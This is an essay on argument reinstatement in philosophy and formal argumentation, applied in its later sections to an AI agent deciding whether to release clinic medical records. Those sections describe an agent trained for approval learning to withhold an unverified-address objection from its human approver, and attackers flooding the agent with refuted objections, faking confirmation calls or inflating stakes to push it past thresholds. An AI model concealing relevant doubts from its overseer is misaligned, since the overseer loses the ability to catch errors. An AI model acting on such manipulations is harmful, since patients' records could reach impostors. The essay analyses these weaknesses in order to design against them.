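People's judgments after reflection are better evidence than their initial ones. Groups do much better than individuals on Wason's task, which suggests that people can recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. This may also have happened to the Luxembourg students who saw the simple chain, since they did not clearly favour accepting A until they had discussed it. (Those who saw the floating version favoured it from the start.) If so, their shift is modest evidence for restored acceptance as a norm,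 because it happened when they had to give each other reasons. But students who wanted to agree with their group would have moved towards any majority. Testing for this would require groups in which most students initially don't accept A.

Prakken has suggested a more limited use for experiments. In his view, a theory of good reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people and set standards that they can meet without too much difficulty, but people need not already meet those standards. On this view, the finding that people judge arguments by degrees is a reason to develop a theory with degrees, but it does not determine what the degrees should be, including whether a defended argument should rank below an unattacked one.

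This seems right, though experiments could probably do a little more. The argument for full restoration relied on a judgement about Ann and Ben, who have equally good evidence that Tweety flies once Ann has learned that the penguin sighting is worthless. An experimenter could describe them both and ask whether Ann should be less confident than Ben. Asking about other people would avoid most of the problem with suspended disbelief, and asking what Ann should believe would distinguish how people think one ought to reason from how they habitually do. If most people still said Ann should be less confident, after agreeing that the sighting was worthless and hearing the case for the opposite answer, defenders of full restoration would have to explain why others don't share a judgement that seemed obvious to them.

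## Refuted objections among reasons for action

Most examples so far concern what to believe. When people argue about what to do, an objection can be defeated without anyone showing it was mistaken. A relative's illness is still a reason to help, even for someone who has a better reason to do something else.

Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, describe three views of how reasons to act relate to reasons to believe. On the first view, a reason to believe something is a reason to perform the act of concluding it. On the second, a reason to act is a reason to believe that one ought to act. On the third, they are separate kinds of reason with a similar logic. If the second view is right, the reinstatement rule applies directly to reasons for action, so someone who has refuted every objection to "I ought to meet my friend" should believe it again.

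Bernard Williams argued in a 1965 essay that conflicts between obligations resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who decides that one of her two conflicting beliefs is true cannot go on holding the other, but someone who gives up one thing she wants for another may still want what she gave up.

### Outweighed and cancelled reasons

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thinks he would be justified in breaking it, and explains this with the idea of a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if it were not also of another morally significant kind. On Ross's view, as Skelton (2024) explains in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories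 of the Right and the Good*, what one ought to do in the end is the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

Ross therefore rejects the absolute conception of moral principles, as Jonathan Dancy calls it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. On that conception, "don't break your promises" means that breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever can be said for it.

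Ross apologises for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests an appearance that may turn out to be an illusion, whereas he means an objective fact about the act. If he broke a promise to a friend in order to prevent an accident, and then found that nobody had been in danger, the duty to prevent the accident would have been only an appearance. But if he did prevent an accident, the promise he broke was real and still counted. Ross thinks he would then feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and would have a duty to make it up to his friend somehow.

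Skelton contrasts this with Richard Price, an eighteenth-century philosopher who wrote that a greater good may "suspend" the influence of rival duties or "set aside" obligations. Price's words fit a cancelled reason, which no longer counts at all. Ross holds that an outweighed duty stays in force, and he compares it to gravity, which still pulls on a body that other forces keep from falling.

### The promise and the hospital

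Suppose that Nadia has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and then hears that her uncle is ill:

- A: Nadia should go to lunch, because she promised.
- B: Nadia should drive her uncle to hospital instead, because he is ill.
- C: Some reply to B.

In the false alarm case, C is that the uncle is well and a neighbour misread his message, so nothing remains of B. In the sedative case, the uncle is ill, but C is that Nadia must not drive because she has taken a strong sedative and might kill someone. She can call an ambulance, which will be slower, and still get to lunch.

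Both versions have the same graph, with attacks = {(B, A), (C, B)}. In both, the grounded extension is {A, C}, so Nadia should keep her promise, and the h-categoriser gives A a strength of 2/3. No method that uses only this graph can distinguish the version in which the uncle is healthy from the one in which he is sick.

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty represents reasons with default rules, such as "if your uncle is ill, drive him to hospital". A reason is the premise of such a rule, and it supports the conclusion only if it has been established. Nadia therefore has no reason to drive in the false alarm, where the premise is false, but she does have one in the sedative case, where a stronger reason defeats it.

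To see whether A regains its full strength, we can use some invented numbers. The promise counts 5 in favour of lunch, the uncle's illness counts 20 in favour of driving, and nothing counts for or against staying at home. Driving on icy roads carries a penalty of 18, and driving under sedation carries a penalty of 100.

| Situation | Lunch | Driving | Staying at home | Lead of lunch over the best alternative |
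|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody mentions the uncle | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| he is ill | 5 | 20 | 0 | −15 |
| it was a false alarm | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| he is ill, but the roads are icy | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| he is ill, but Nadia has taken a sedative | 5 | −80 | 0 | 5 |

If the promise, the illness and the danger have weights a, b and c, lunch leads by a − max(0, b − c). When lunch wins, Pollock's subtraction gives A the same strength on the chain. If the danger weighs less than the illness, the icy roads only weaken the case for driving, and the remaining b − c still counts against lunch. Once the danger weighs at least as much as the illness, lunch has its full lead of a back.

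In the sedative case, the uncle's need is as great as ever, but it is a reason to drive him to hospital. It is no reason to skip lunch and stay at home, because that would not get him there either. This favours full restoration even where C outweighs B without discrediting B, the kind of case in which full restoration was hardest to defend for beliefs.

The same case is a problem for Horty. According to a principle that Nair and Horty find in both Horty's theory and Pollock's, one should accept what a reason supports unless a stronger reason for a conflicting conclusion rebuts it or something removes it from consideration. In the sedative case, the uncle's illness is a stronger reason than the promise and supports a conflicting act. Read literally, the principle keeps the promise defeated, in line with Horty's rejection of direct reinstatement. Nadia could then break her promise to her friend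 because of a drive she is not going to make. This case supports Prakken's side better than his own example about the thief, because it doesn't depend on a theory of sentencing.

Horty could answer that driving is not a real option for Nadia, so nothing competes with lunch. Nair and Horty do stress settling which acts are compatible before weighing the reasons for them. But ruling out the drive before comparing it with lunch gives the same result as letting C defeat B and then reinstating A.

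The promise recovers only because the sedative is a reason against driving and not a reason to do some third thing. Suppose instead that Nadia is about to fetch her uncle when she sees a man drowning in a canal. Rescuing him is more urgent than the drive, but it also makes her miss lunch. C then attacks both A and B, so A stays out. Many conflicts of duty are like this, because the strongest duty takes up the time all the others need.

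The uncle's illness may also be a reason to do something else that conflicts with lunch. If he is frightened and the ambulance will take two hours, perhaps Nadia should sit with him. The sedative does not defeat that argument. As in Beth's case, a fact that survives the refutation of B may support a different argument against A. Neither case is evidence for full restoration or for residual weakening, because A still has an undefeated attacker in both.

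### When the losing option stays open

Nair and Horty describe a man called Max who would rather not go to a distant relative's wedding, because it comes at an inconvenient time. Two aunts he likes, Olive and Petunia, will be there. He would not go to see only one of them, but he would go to see both.

Suppose the inconvenience counts 5 in favour of staying at home and each aunt counts 3 in favour of going. Staying at home leads by 5 if neither aunt is going and by 2 if only Olive is. If both are going, it loses by 1. Olive's presence doesn't change the decision by itself, but it weakens the case for staying at home enough that adding Petunia's would change it. If Olive cancels and Petunia isn't going, the lead goes back to 5.

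This result favours residual weakening. Max can still go to the wedding, and each aunt makes it a better alternative, whereas the sedative makes driving worse than doing nothing. A defender of full restoration can object that the reason to see Olive has not been refuted and is just too weak to win. But Modgil and Prakken's test for rebuttals would remove the arrow from Olive, because its target is stronger. Nothing would then appear to count against Max's reason for staying at home.

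Adding weights does not always work. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, each of two symptoms alone is a reason to give a patient a drug, because it suggests a disease that the drug treats. Together they suggest a third disease, for which the drug is unsuitable. So even someone who knows the weight of every defeated reason may not know how much those reasons weigh together.

### Disablers and attenuators

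Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) distinguishes several ways one consideration can affect another. A disabler stops something from being a reason. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but not if someone extracted it by threats. The threats need not be a reason to do the opposite. An attenuator only weakens a reason.

| What Nadia learns | Is her uncle ill? | Is that a reason to drive him to hospital? |
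|---|---|---|
| a neighbour misread the message | no | no |
| the hospital treats this illness only at home | yes | no |
| a friend of his can drive him a little later | yes | yes, but a weaker one |
| she has taken a sedative | yes | yes, but the danger outweighs it |

The hospital's policy is a disabler, so lunch regains its full lead of 5. The friend's offer is an attenuator. If it reduces the weight of the illness from 20 to 3, lunch leads by only 2. Nadia should still go, but the case for going is weaker than if her uncle were well. This residual weakening seems right, because getting him to hospital sooner would still do some good.

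Some philosophers think we don't need a separate category of disablers. We could instead say that only a freely given promise is a reason, just as Prakken wrote exceptions into the rules about Beth. This changes how we describe the reason, but not whether any of it still counts against lunch.

### Excluded reasons

Joseph Raz thought that some reasons are defeated without being outweighed or cancelled. In an example that Nair and Horty retell, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give the boy an excellent education, but Colin worries that choosing it would undermine support for public education. He has also promised his wife to base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. Raz calls this promise an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

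This is also a three-argument chain, in which A is the quality of the school, B is the worry about public education, and C is the promise. Suppose B outweighs A, so the balance of reasons is against the private school. Raz holds that Colin should still act on A, because the promise excludes B. This example favours full restoration even more clearly than the sedative example does. If the worry still slightly weakened the case for the school, Colin would be giving it some weight, which he promised not to do.

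Philosophers disagree about whether exclusion is a kind of undercutting. Nair and Horty treat an exclusionary reason as an undercutter that applies to action, so on their view Colin should disregard his worry as he would an unreliable witness. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* contrasts exclusion with undercutting. The two do seem to differ, because an unreliable witness gives no evidence, while an excluded reason remains valid on Raz's account. Colin's choice may still harm public education, and he could regret that harm even though he was right to leave it out of his decision.

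Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. One alternative is that Colin's promise only outweighs his worry. We could try to test this by imagining much greater harm to public education, which should change his decision if the promise outweighs the worry but make no difference if the promise excludes it. However, sufficiently great harm might also be a reason to break the promise, so Colin could reach the same decision on either account. This makes it hard to show that exclusion does anything weights could not.

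### Moral residue

Nadia goes to lunch in both the false-alarm case and the sedative case, but in the sedative case she still has something left to deal with. She might regret that her uncle had to wait, explain why she couldn't drive him, and visit him afterwards. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for what a losing reason leaves behind.

Williams and Ruth Marcus used residue to argue that some moral conflicts are genuine dilemmas, in which a person does wrong whatever she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* illustrates the argument with a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described. The Germans had killed the student's brother, and he had to choose between fighting them and staying with his mother, who depended on him:

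1. Whichever he chooses, it will be appropriate for him to feel remorse or guilt.
2. Remorse and guilt are appropriate only if one has done something wrong.
3. Therefore, he will do wrong whichever he chooses.

One reply is that premise 1 assumes what it is meant to prove. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad in some way, but the feeling may be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain intensely and still know that she acted rightly. *I dilemmi morali e il significato del rincrescimento* (Ostinelli 2009) likewise argues against Williams that an agent's regret is not enough to establish a genuine dilemma.

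Another reply is that someone can owe an apology or some kind of repair without having done wrong. Ross thought this about the friend in his example. He also believed that one duty could outweigh the other, so he accepted residue but not dilemmas.

This is enough to explain the sedative case. Nadia can regret her uncle's wait and owe him an explanation while the case for lunch still leads by 5. Her regret shows that the illness mattered, not that she should have been less sure about keeping her promise. So residue does not support residual weakening, though the two are easy to confuse.

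*How Should One Feel?* (2002) goes further and denies that a truly admirable person would feel guilt, remorse or regret after a dilemma. It challenges three common defences of such feelings: that they show commitment to the moral ends one did not serve, that they are by-products of a good moral education, and that they reflect the wrongness of the act. Even if this is right, it removes only the feelings, and Nadia still has to call the ambulance.

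A better reason to doubt that residue is what remains of a defeated reason is that residue can appear where there was no such reason. A coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for a team may still offer Belinda encouragement and advice, which Simon Blackburn regards as basic decency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy whose sled slides under his car. Bill did nothing wrong and had no reason to act differently, yet most people would understand if he felt something like guilt. We therefore can't use how bad someone feels afterwards to judge how strong a defeated objection still is.

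Sometimes neither reason defeats the other. Nair and Horty imagine someone who has accidentally promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same night. Horty's 2012 book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, develops two logics for such conflicts. In one, she ought to dine with each twin, although she can't do both, while in the other her only obligation is to dine with one or the other. *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal* (Cholbi 2016) responds to Williams by treating that denial as an ideal that guides deliberation. Full restoration applies only once something has defeated the attacker, so none of this bears on it.

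### Residue as an extra argument

A defender of full restoration can represent Nadia's unfinished business by adding another argument:

- R: Nadia should call an ambulance and visit her uncle later, because he is ill.

R does not attack A, because she can do both and still go to lunch. In the false alarm, C shows that the uncle is well, so it attacks R as well as B. In the sedative case, C attacks only the step from the uncle's illness to driving him.

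| Version | Attacks | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | (B, A), (C, B), (C, R) | {A, C} |
| Sedative | (B, A), (C, B) | {A, C, R} |

The graphs now reflect the difference between the two cases. Nadia should go to lunch in both, but she has something more to do for her uncle only if he is ill. The h-categoriser still gives A a strength of 2/3 in both cases. It gives R a strength of 1 in the sedative case and 1/2 in the false alarm, so the argument for calling an ambulance keeps half its strength even when the uncle is healthy.

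R and B share the premise that the uncle is ill, which answers the objection that R separates the residue from the reason that produced it. One might raise that objection because, for Ross, the duty to make amends to a friend comes from the promise itself. But the arguments for keeping the promise and for making amends would likewise share the premise that one had made a promise. Refuting that premise would defeat both, whereas outweighing the promised act would leave the argument for making amends undefeated.

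Void precedence is also unreliable for giving each option a single score that includes its residue, meaning what it leaves undone. *Social Argumentation Systems* (Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) points out that a principle for evaluating arguments may be desirable in one application and undesirable in another, so void precedence might suit measuring residue better than deciding what to do. It would correctly give Nadia's lunch a lower score when her uncle is ill than when nobody has mentioned him. But it would also lower the score after the false alarm, when she has nothing to regret and owes him nothing.

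## What the principle commits an AI agent to

An AI agent that reasons with arguments must eventually turn its assessment of them into an action. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the process into four stages:

1. The system forms arguments and records which of them attack or support others.
2. It gives each argument a starting score, or decides which of two conflicting arguments to prefer.
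3. An acceptance semantics or a gradual formula determines each argument's final status.
4. A fixed rule turns these results into a choice, or a language model (an AI system that produces text) makes the choice after seeing them.

Reinstatement enters at the third stage, but the agent's caution depends on the other three as well. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to answer requests for medical records:

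- A: The agent should send the patient's records, because the patient asked for them.
- B: It should not send them, because the request came from an unverified address.
- C: The address does not matter, because the patient confirmed the request by phone.

B attacks A, and C attacks B.

### Values that decide which attacks succeed

In Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks, whether an attack succeeds depends on the agent's priorities. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* (2021), Sarah can't afford both a new car and a holiday. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but if she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the attack and keep her old car. Someone who loves cars would give up the holiday, and neither person is irrational.

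These frameworks extend Dung's arguments and attacks with a set of values, a function that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values. X defeats Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not prefer Y's value to X's. One then deletes the attacks that are not defeats for that audience and applies Dung's semantics to the arguments and the remaining attacks.

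Suppose argument A promotes patients' access to their own records, argument B protects confidentiality, and argument C reports a fact. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign factual arguments the value of truth, which every audience must rank first, since otherwise people could reject facts they disliked.

| The clinic's ranking | Without the phone call | With the phone call |
|---|---|---|
| confidentiality above access | B defeats A: don't send | C defeats B: send |
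| access above confidentiality | B's attack fails: send | C defeats B: send |

The ranking of values matters only when nobody has phoned, and only if B is treated as an argument about confidentiality. B could also express a factual doubt about whether the patient ever asked. B's value would then be truth, and no ranking would let the clinic ignore it. The designer has to choose between these readings before anyone ranks the values.

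The reply can also appeal to a value. Suppose C is instead the argument that the agent should not wait for verification, because a surgeon needs the records tonight. C then promotes health, and the three values have six possible rankings. The agent refuses to send the records only under the two rankings that put confidentiality first.

Value-based frameworks go further than full restoration, because they can remove an objection that no one has refuted. A clinic that prefers access treats A exactly as it would if the address had been verified, even when B is true and unanswered. Designers who want the agent to remain a little cautious in such cases need to add degrees of strength.

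### A threshold of 0.7

Under full restoration, the agent accepts A and C and sends the records as if no doubt had arisen. Under the h-categoriser, A has a strength of 2/3, so an agent that requires a strength of at least 0.7 does not send them. Both agents have the same three arguments, and neither has any reason to doubt the phone call.

The table shows what an agent using the h-categoriser does at four thresholds.

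| Threshold | B unanswered (0.5) | One confirmation (0.67) | Two separate confirmations (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | send | send | send |
| 0.6 | don't send | send | send |
| 0.7 | don't send | don't send | send |
| 0.9 | don't send | don't send | don't send |

With a threshold of 0.6, the agent makes the same decisions here as one that follows Dung. At 0.5, it sends the records even though nobody has answered the objection, and at 0.9 it needs eight separate confirmations. So the agent's caution depends on both the formula and the threshold. A designer might pick the h-categoriser because it is well known and 0.7 because it sounds prudent, without noticing that one phone call is then not enough to clear a request. That choice sets the balance between confidentiality and access, and the clinic might have set it differently.

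The 0.7 agent is also, oddly, more willing to act on an unexamined request than on one that has been checked and confirmed. If nobody checks the address, A has no attackers and a strength of 1, so the agent sends the records. If somebody checks the address, finds it unverified and confirms the request by phone, the agent refuses. As with the ferry, the problem comes partly from giving an unexamined argument full strength.

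### Flooding the agent with objections

Someone who wants to stop the agent from acting can exploit residual weakening. Refuted objections add up under the h-categoriser, so he only has to keep sending the clinic foolish reasons to withhold the records. One refuted objection is enough to stop the agent at a threshold of 0.7, and two are enough at 0.6. Defending A takes much more work than attacking it. After ten objections, the agent needs 23 separate refutations of each to bring A back to 0.7.

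Full restoration removes this accumulation, but an agent that uses it can still be overwhelmed. It must refute every objection, because missing even one blocks the action. If it has a 99 per cent chance of refuting each bad objection, independently of the others, it has a 37 per cent chance of refuting all 100 out of 100.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) simulated flooding in a system that selects arguments for public deliberation. To separate the effects of volume and repetition, the study compared coalitions that promoted a single position with equally prolific groups whose members labelled the links between arguments independently. Although the system discounts identical assertions aimed at one target, the study concludes that the system cannot absorb "many voices saying one thing," which a single attacker can imitate by controlling many accounts.

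A formula can also err in the other direction. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, propose a method in which language models score how strongly each argument in a debate attacks each of the others, and a fixed formula then ranks the arguments. With its default settings, the formula is:

strength(X) = (1 + 0.6 × total strength of X's defenders) / (1 + total strength of X's attackers)

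If every attack has full weight, C has a strength of 1, B has 0.5, and A has 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07. A request that survived an objection therefore scores higher than one that nobody questioned. Ten refuted objections raise A to 1.17, and adding more cannot raise it above 1.2. Someone who wanted the records could raise the score slightly by planting weak objections and refuting them. Misra and colleagues intend the score to measure how well an argument holds up within a debate, not whether it is true, so using it unchanged to authorise actions would be a mistake.

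### Sudden reversals and false defenders

Under full restoration, one new argument can reverse the decision. Suppose two more arguments arrive:

- D: The phone call proves nothing, because the agent took the number from the email.
- E: The number is safe to use, because it is also in the patient's file.

D attacks C, and E attacks D. An agent that follows Dung would send the records after hearing C, refuse after hearing D, and be willing to send them again after hearing E. If it sends them before hearing D, it can't take them back. Only arguments the agent hears before it acts can affect its decision, so an impostor will try to make the last of them.

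The h-categoriser's scores for A change less, from 0.67 to 0.6 to 0.625. But the agent must either send the records or not, so with a threshold of 0.61 it reverses its decision just as often. With a threshold of 0.55 it never reverses its decision. This is worse, because if the phone number came from the email, an impostor may have answered, so D is an excellent reason not to send the records.

So the reversals are acceptable in themselves, but dangerous when a false argument causes them. If an impostor phones the clinic and claims to be the patient, his call removes a sound objection, and under full restoration A then has the same standing as a request nobody questioned. Under the h-categoriser, the call raises A only from 0.5 to 0.67. This gives some protection if the threshold is 0.7, but an impostor who can make one false call can probably arrange a second, which would raise A above the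 threshold.

A better design would score C by how hard it is to fake. Under DF-QuAD, if A and B both have base scores of 1, A's final strength equals C's base score. The designer might give 0.5 to an incoming call and 0.95 to a call that the clinic makes to the number on file. An agent with a threshold of 0.7 would then refuse after one incoming call, but send the records after one call to the number on file. Two incoming calls would still raise A to 0.75, above the threshold, so the designer must also have the agent count repeated calls from one source as a single argument.

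*GRASP*'s "Defense Reinstatement" axiom would make false defenders more dangerous, because it treats an attack as neutralised if anything attacks the attacker. Dung also requires the defender to be accepted. After D has exposed the phone call (C) as worthless, Dung's theory rejects A, but under the axiom A still counts as "structurally sufficient" because C attacks B. The numerical formula does respond to D, which lowers A from 1.07 to 0.63.

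### Whether to mention an objection one can answer

In experiments in Dubai, Rahwan and colleagues found that readers' confidence in an argument did not fully recover even after an objection to it was refuted. They suggest that a persuasive agent may therefore do best to avoid any discussion that could reveal an objection, even one it can answer. It should still be ready to refute the objection if the user raises it.

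Suppose a staff member must approve each release of records. The agent could report only that the patient requested them, or it could add that the address was unverified and that someone confirmed the request by phone. If she reacts like the readers in Dubai, the fuller report will leave her less confident, so an agent trained to win approval would learn not to mention that the address was unverified.

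The omission does no harm if the phone call settled the matter. But the staff member may know that this patient is in intensive care and can't have phoned anyone, and she can use that knowledge only if the agent tells her about the call. Full restoration doesn't justify the agent's silence, because it applies only after an objection has been defeated, and her job is to check whether it has been.

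*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason to worry about one-sided advice. When a single adviser argued for one answer, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 per cent while their accuracy fell. When two sides debated the same subtopic, confidence and accuracy both rose. An agent that mentions an objection and refutes it gives the judge something to check, though this is not the same as having an opponent press the objection.

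It is also unclear whether the advice helps an agent persuade people. The Dubai experiments did not test what happens when someone later discovers an objection that an agent concealed, and supporters of procatalepsis recommend raising objections first. A better design for an agent that needs approval would reward it when the approver decides correctly, not whenever she says yes. The agent could then mention the unverified address without being penalised for her doubts.

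### Language models that build and score arguments

Several recent systems have a language model generate arguments for and against a claim, estimate their base scores, and apply a gradual formula. One of the best known is ArgLLM (Freedman and colleagues, 2025). As *MArgE* (2025) describes it, ArgLLM counts a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5.

This cut-off can have odd results when every argument starts at a neutral 0.5. The designer of the clinic's agent could treat A itself as the claim, with B attacking it. Alternatively, the claim could be "send the records", with the patient's request supporting it and the unverified address attacking it. DF-QuAD gives the claim these strengths:

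| Situation | The request is the claim | The request supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| no objection | 0.5: send | 0.75: send |
| B unanswered | 0.25: don't send | 0.5: send |
| C attacks B | 0.375: don't send | 0.625: send |

The phone call changes the score in both versions but not the decision. In the first version the agent refuses even after the patient has confirmed, and in the second it sends the records even if nobody has confirmed. Changing the formula doesn't solve this. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) evaluates debates with quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths of the attackers. In the first version, this formula gives A 0.4 before the call and 0.43 after it, so the agent still refuses.

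Some systems don't let an argument defend a claim by attacking its attacker, B. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), for example, uses only arguments that directly attack or support the claim, but it adds a useful third verdict, "uncertain", which an agent could treat as an instruction to ask someone.

Han and colleagues tested how much such methods help. On 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates and discussions, a language model that answered directly was right 74.4 per cent of the time. ArgLLM did worse, at about 65 per cent. Their method reached 78.4 per cent. It generates arguments from each speaker's point of view and uses another model's estimate of the claim's probability as the claim's starting value.

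In one example, a small recovery changes the system's prediction. The claim is that the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport won the audience over. Two speakers' arguments count against the claim, and two rebuttals weaken those arguments. The rebuttals raise the claim's score from 0.492, just below the cut-off, to 0.526, so the system correctly predicts a win.

But the results as a whole provide little evidence about reinstatement. When the system generated only direct arguments for and against the claim, its accuracy was 78.3 per cent. Adding a second layer of arguments, which allows replies to objections, raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Han and colleagues also tried grounded semantics for checking facts against retrieved documents. With ten documents per question, the grounded extension contained all ten in 73 to 94 per cent of cases, depending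 on the dataset. In those cases no document had been defeated, so none could be reinstated.

Language models' rankings of arguments agree more when a fixed formula computes them. When six models ranked the arguments in a debate directly, the average correlation between their rankings was between 0.31 and 0.34. When the models scored only the attacks and Misra and colleagues computed the rankings with the *GRASP* formula, it was about 0.62. This consistency is useful for an agent whose decisions people need to audit, but models that share a formula could also make the same mistake.

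### Whether language models restore a defended argument

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) reports the most direct test. Seven models received puzzles in which Alice says that a train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, Charlie says that Bob is lying, and so on. Each extra witness reverses the correct answer, so a model should believe Alice if the chain has an odd number of witnesses.

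On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o was right 72 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77 per cent. Most of the models did better on chains with an odd number of witnesses, but this is weak evidence that they understood reinstatement, because they tended to believe the first witness regardless of what followed. GPT-4o usually solved the puzzle with two witnesses and failed with four. We can credit a model with following the defence only if it solves both the three-witness and the four-witness puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model designed for reasoning, answered all 75 of its chain puzzles correctly. On 262 harder puzzles with several lines of attack it scored 92 per cent, and every mistake was believing a witness it should have rejected.

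The puzzles' wording is flawed. They instruct the model to believe witnesses "unless there is testimony that they are lying". In the three-witness chain, there is such testimony against Alice, even though Charlie has discredited it. A model that took the instruction literally would reject her and be marked wrong, because the scoring assumes reinstatement.

Newer models handle much more complicated problems. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems, most of which use grounded semantics. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completely solved 82.4 per cent of them. They did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. In one of the twelve tasks, the model must change a set of rules and premises so that an attacked claim becomes justified.

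Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model by rewarding correct answers, which raised its success on new problems from 20 to 53 per cent. Its success at constructing changes rose from 24 to 80 per cent, but its success at analysing which claims were justified rose only from 16 to 27 per cent. The reward depends on whether the change produces the required result, not on whether the added premises are true in the real world. That is reasonable for a logic exercise, but in an agent that handles medical records, skill at producing defenders would be dangerous without equal skill at checking them.

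All these tests concern whether an argument is accepted again, and there is less evidence about whether it regains its strength. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) asked four older models to rank the arguments in debates and compared the rankings with those of a gradual formula. Even with the best instructions, the average correlation was only 0.46 on short debates and 0.35 on the play *Twelve Angry Men*. These correlations measure agreement with one formula, so we can't infer from them whether the models restored defended arguments fully.

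Language models' stated confidence does not seem to show the drop that experimenters found in people. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), models that defended their answers against another model's criticism did not become less confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku's average confidence that it would win debates against itself rose from 71 per cent at the opening to 83 per cent at the close. But neither study established that the models had refuted the objections, and a model that ignored criticism would show the same pattern.

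A related experiment suggests that models may also overreact when someone withdraws a reason. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose a candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if none had priority. They then withdrew the priority. When the candidate who lost priority also had the highest score, the models kept the right answer only 47 per cent of the time. When the answer needed to change, they were right 93 per cent of the time. Brief reasoning before answering raised the first figure to 75 per cent. The experiment doesn't test reinstatement, because nobody defeats an attacker. But an agent with the same weakness might refuse to send the records after the clinic discounted a phone call, even if the patient had also confirmed in person.

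### Caps, explicit doubts and thresholds

One way to stop flooding is to cap the damage that objections can do together, for example by counting only the strongest. With this cap, the h-categoriser can reproduce Dung's verdicts exactly in any finite framework without cycles. The arguments that Dung's theory accepts are the ones with strengths above 0.618, the value that strengths approach along a long chain of attacks. This works because an attacker above 0.618 pushes its target below that value, and an argument whose attackers are all below it ends up above it. An agent with this cap and this threshold would act on an argument whose attackers had been defeated as if it had never been attacked, although the argument's score would remain lower.

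The cap doesn't help an agent that needs 0.7, since one refuted objection still leaves A at 2/3. It also ignores objections that really do add up, as in the blue car case, where two partly answered objections outweighed one unanswered one. Grouping similar objections is more precise. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) notes that a very large number of counter-arguments may come from a single line of reasoning with tiny variations. An agent could count a hundred such variations once and still count an unverified address and a mismatched date of birth separately. However, an attacker will try to make copies look independent.

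Another remedy is to state the remaining doubt as an argument. If the agent is uneasy because it took the phone number from the email, it should add that doubt as argument D, which attacks C and so blocks the action. It can then look up the number in the patient's file. If the numbers match, that gives it argument E, which defeats D, and the agent can act. A score of 2/3 doesn't show the agent what is still wrong. This remedy works only if the agent thinks of D, and an adversary can keep inventing new doubts, so the agent still needs a way to group them.

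Explicit doubts can have degrees too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers structured arguments that an advanced AI system is safe enough, and estimates how much refuting each doubt would raise confidence in the main claim. In its example, refuting one doubt adds 0.08 and refuting another adds 0.03, which suggests starting with the first.

The third remedy is to raise the threshold with the stakes. If sending the records to the real patient does some amount of good and sending them to an impostor does some amount of harm, the agent should send them when:

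probability that the request is genuine > harm / (harm + good)

Suppose that 90 per cent of requests from unverified addresses are genuine, and that 95 per cent of real patients but only 5 per cent of impostors pass the phone check. A successful check raises the odds that a request is genuine from 9:1 to 171:1, a probability of 99.4 per cent.

| What the patient wants | Harm compared with good | Threshold | Before the call (90%) | After the call (99.4%) |
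|---|---|---|---|---|
| an appointment time | equal | 50% | send | send |
| a vaccination record | 4 times | 80% | send | send |
| psychiatric notes | 99 times | 99% | don't send | send |

Here the phone call makes a difference where it should. The same thresholds would not work for the h-categoriser, because its scores aren't probabilities. An agent that applied them would need 98 separate confirmations before sending the psychiatric notes.

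This is the only one of the three remedies that makes the designer state how much a wrong disclosure matters. It works best together with explicit doubts, which tell the agent what to check when the probability is too low. But an impostor can also manipulate the agent's estimate of the stakes. If he claims that a surgeon needs the psychiatric notes tonight, and the agent believes that sending them would now do 20 times as much good, the threshold falls from 99 to 83 per cent. The agent would then send the notes without a phone call, so it should verify the emergency before lowering the threshold.
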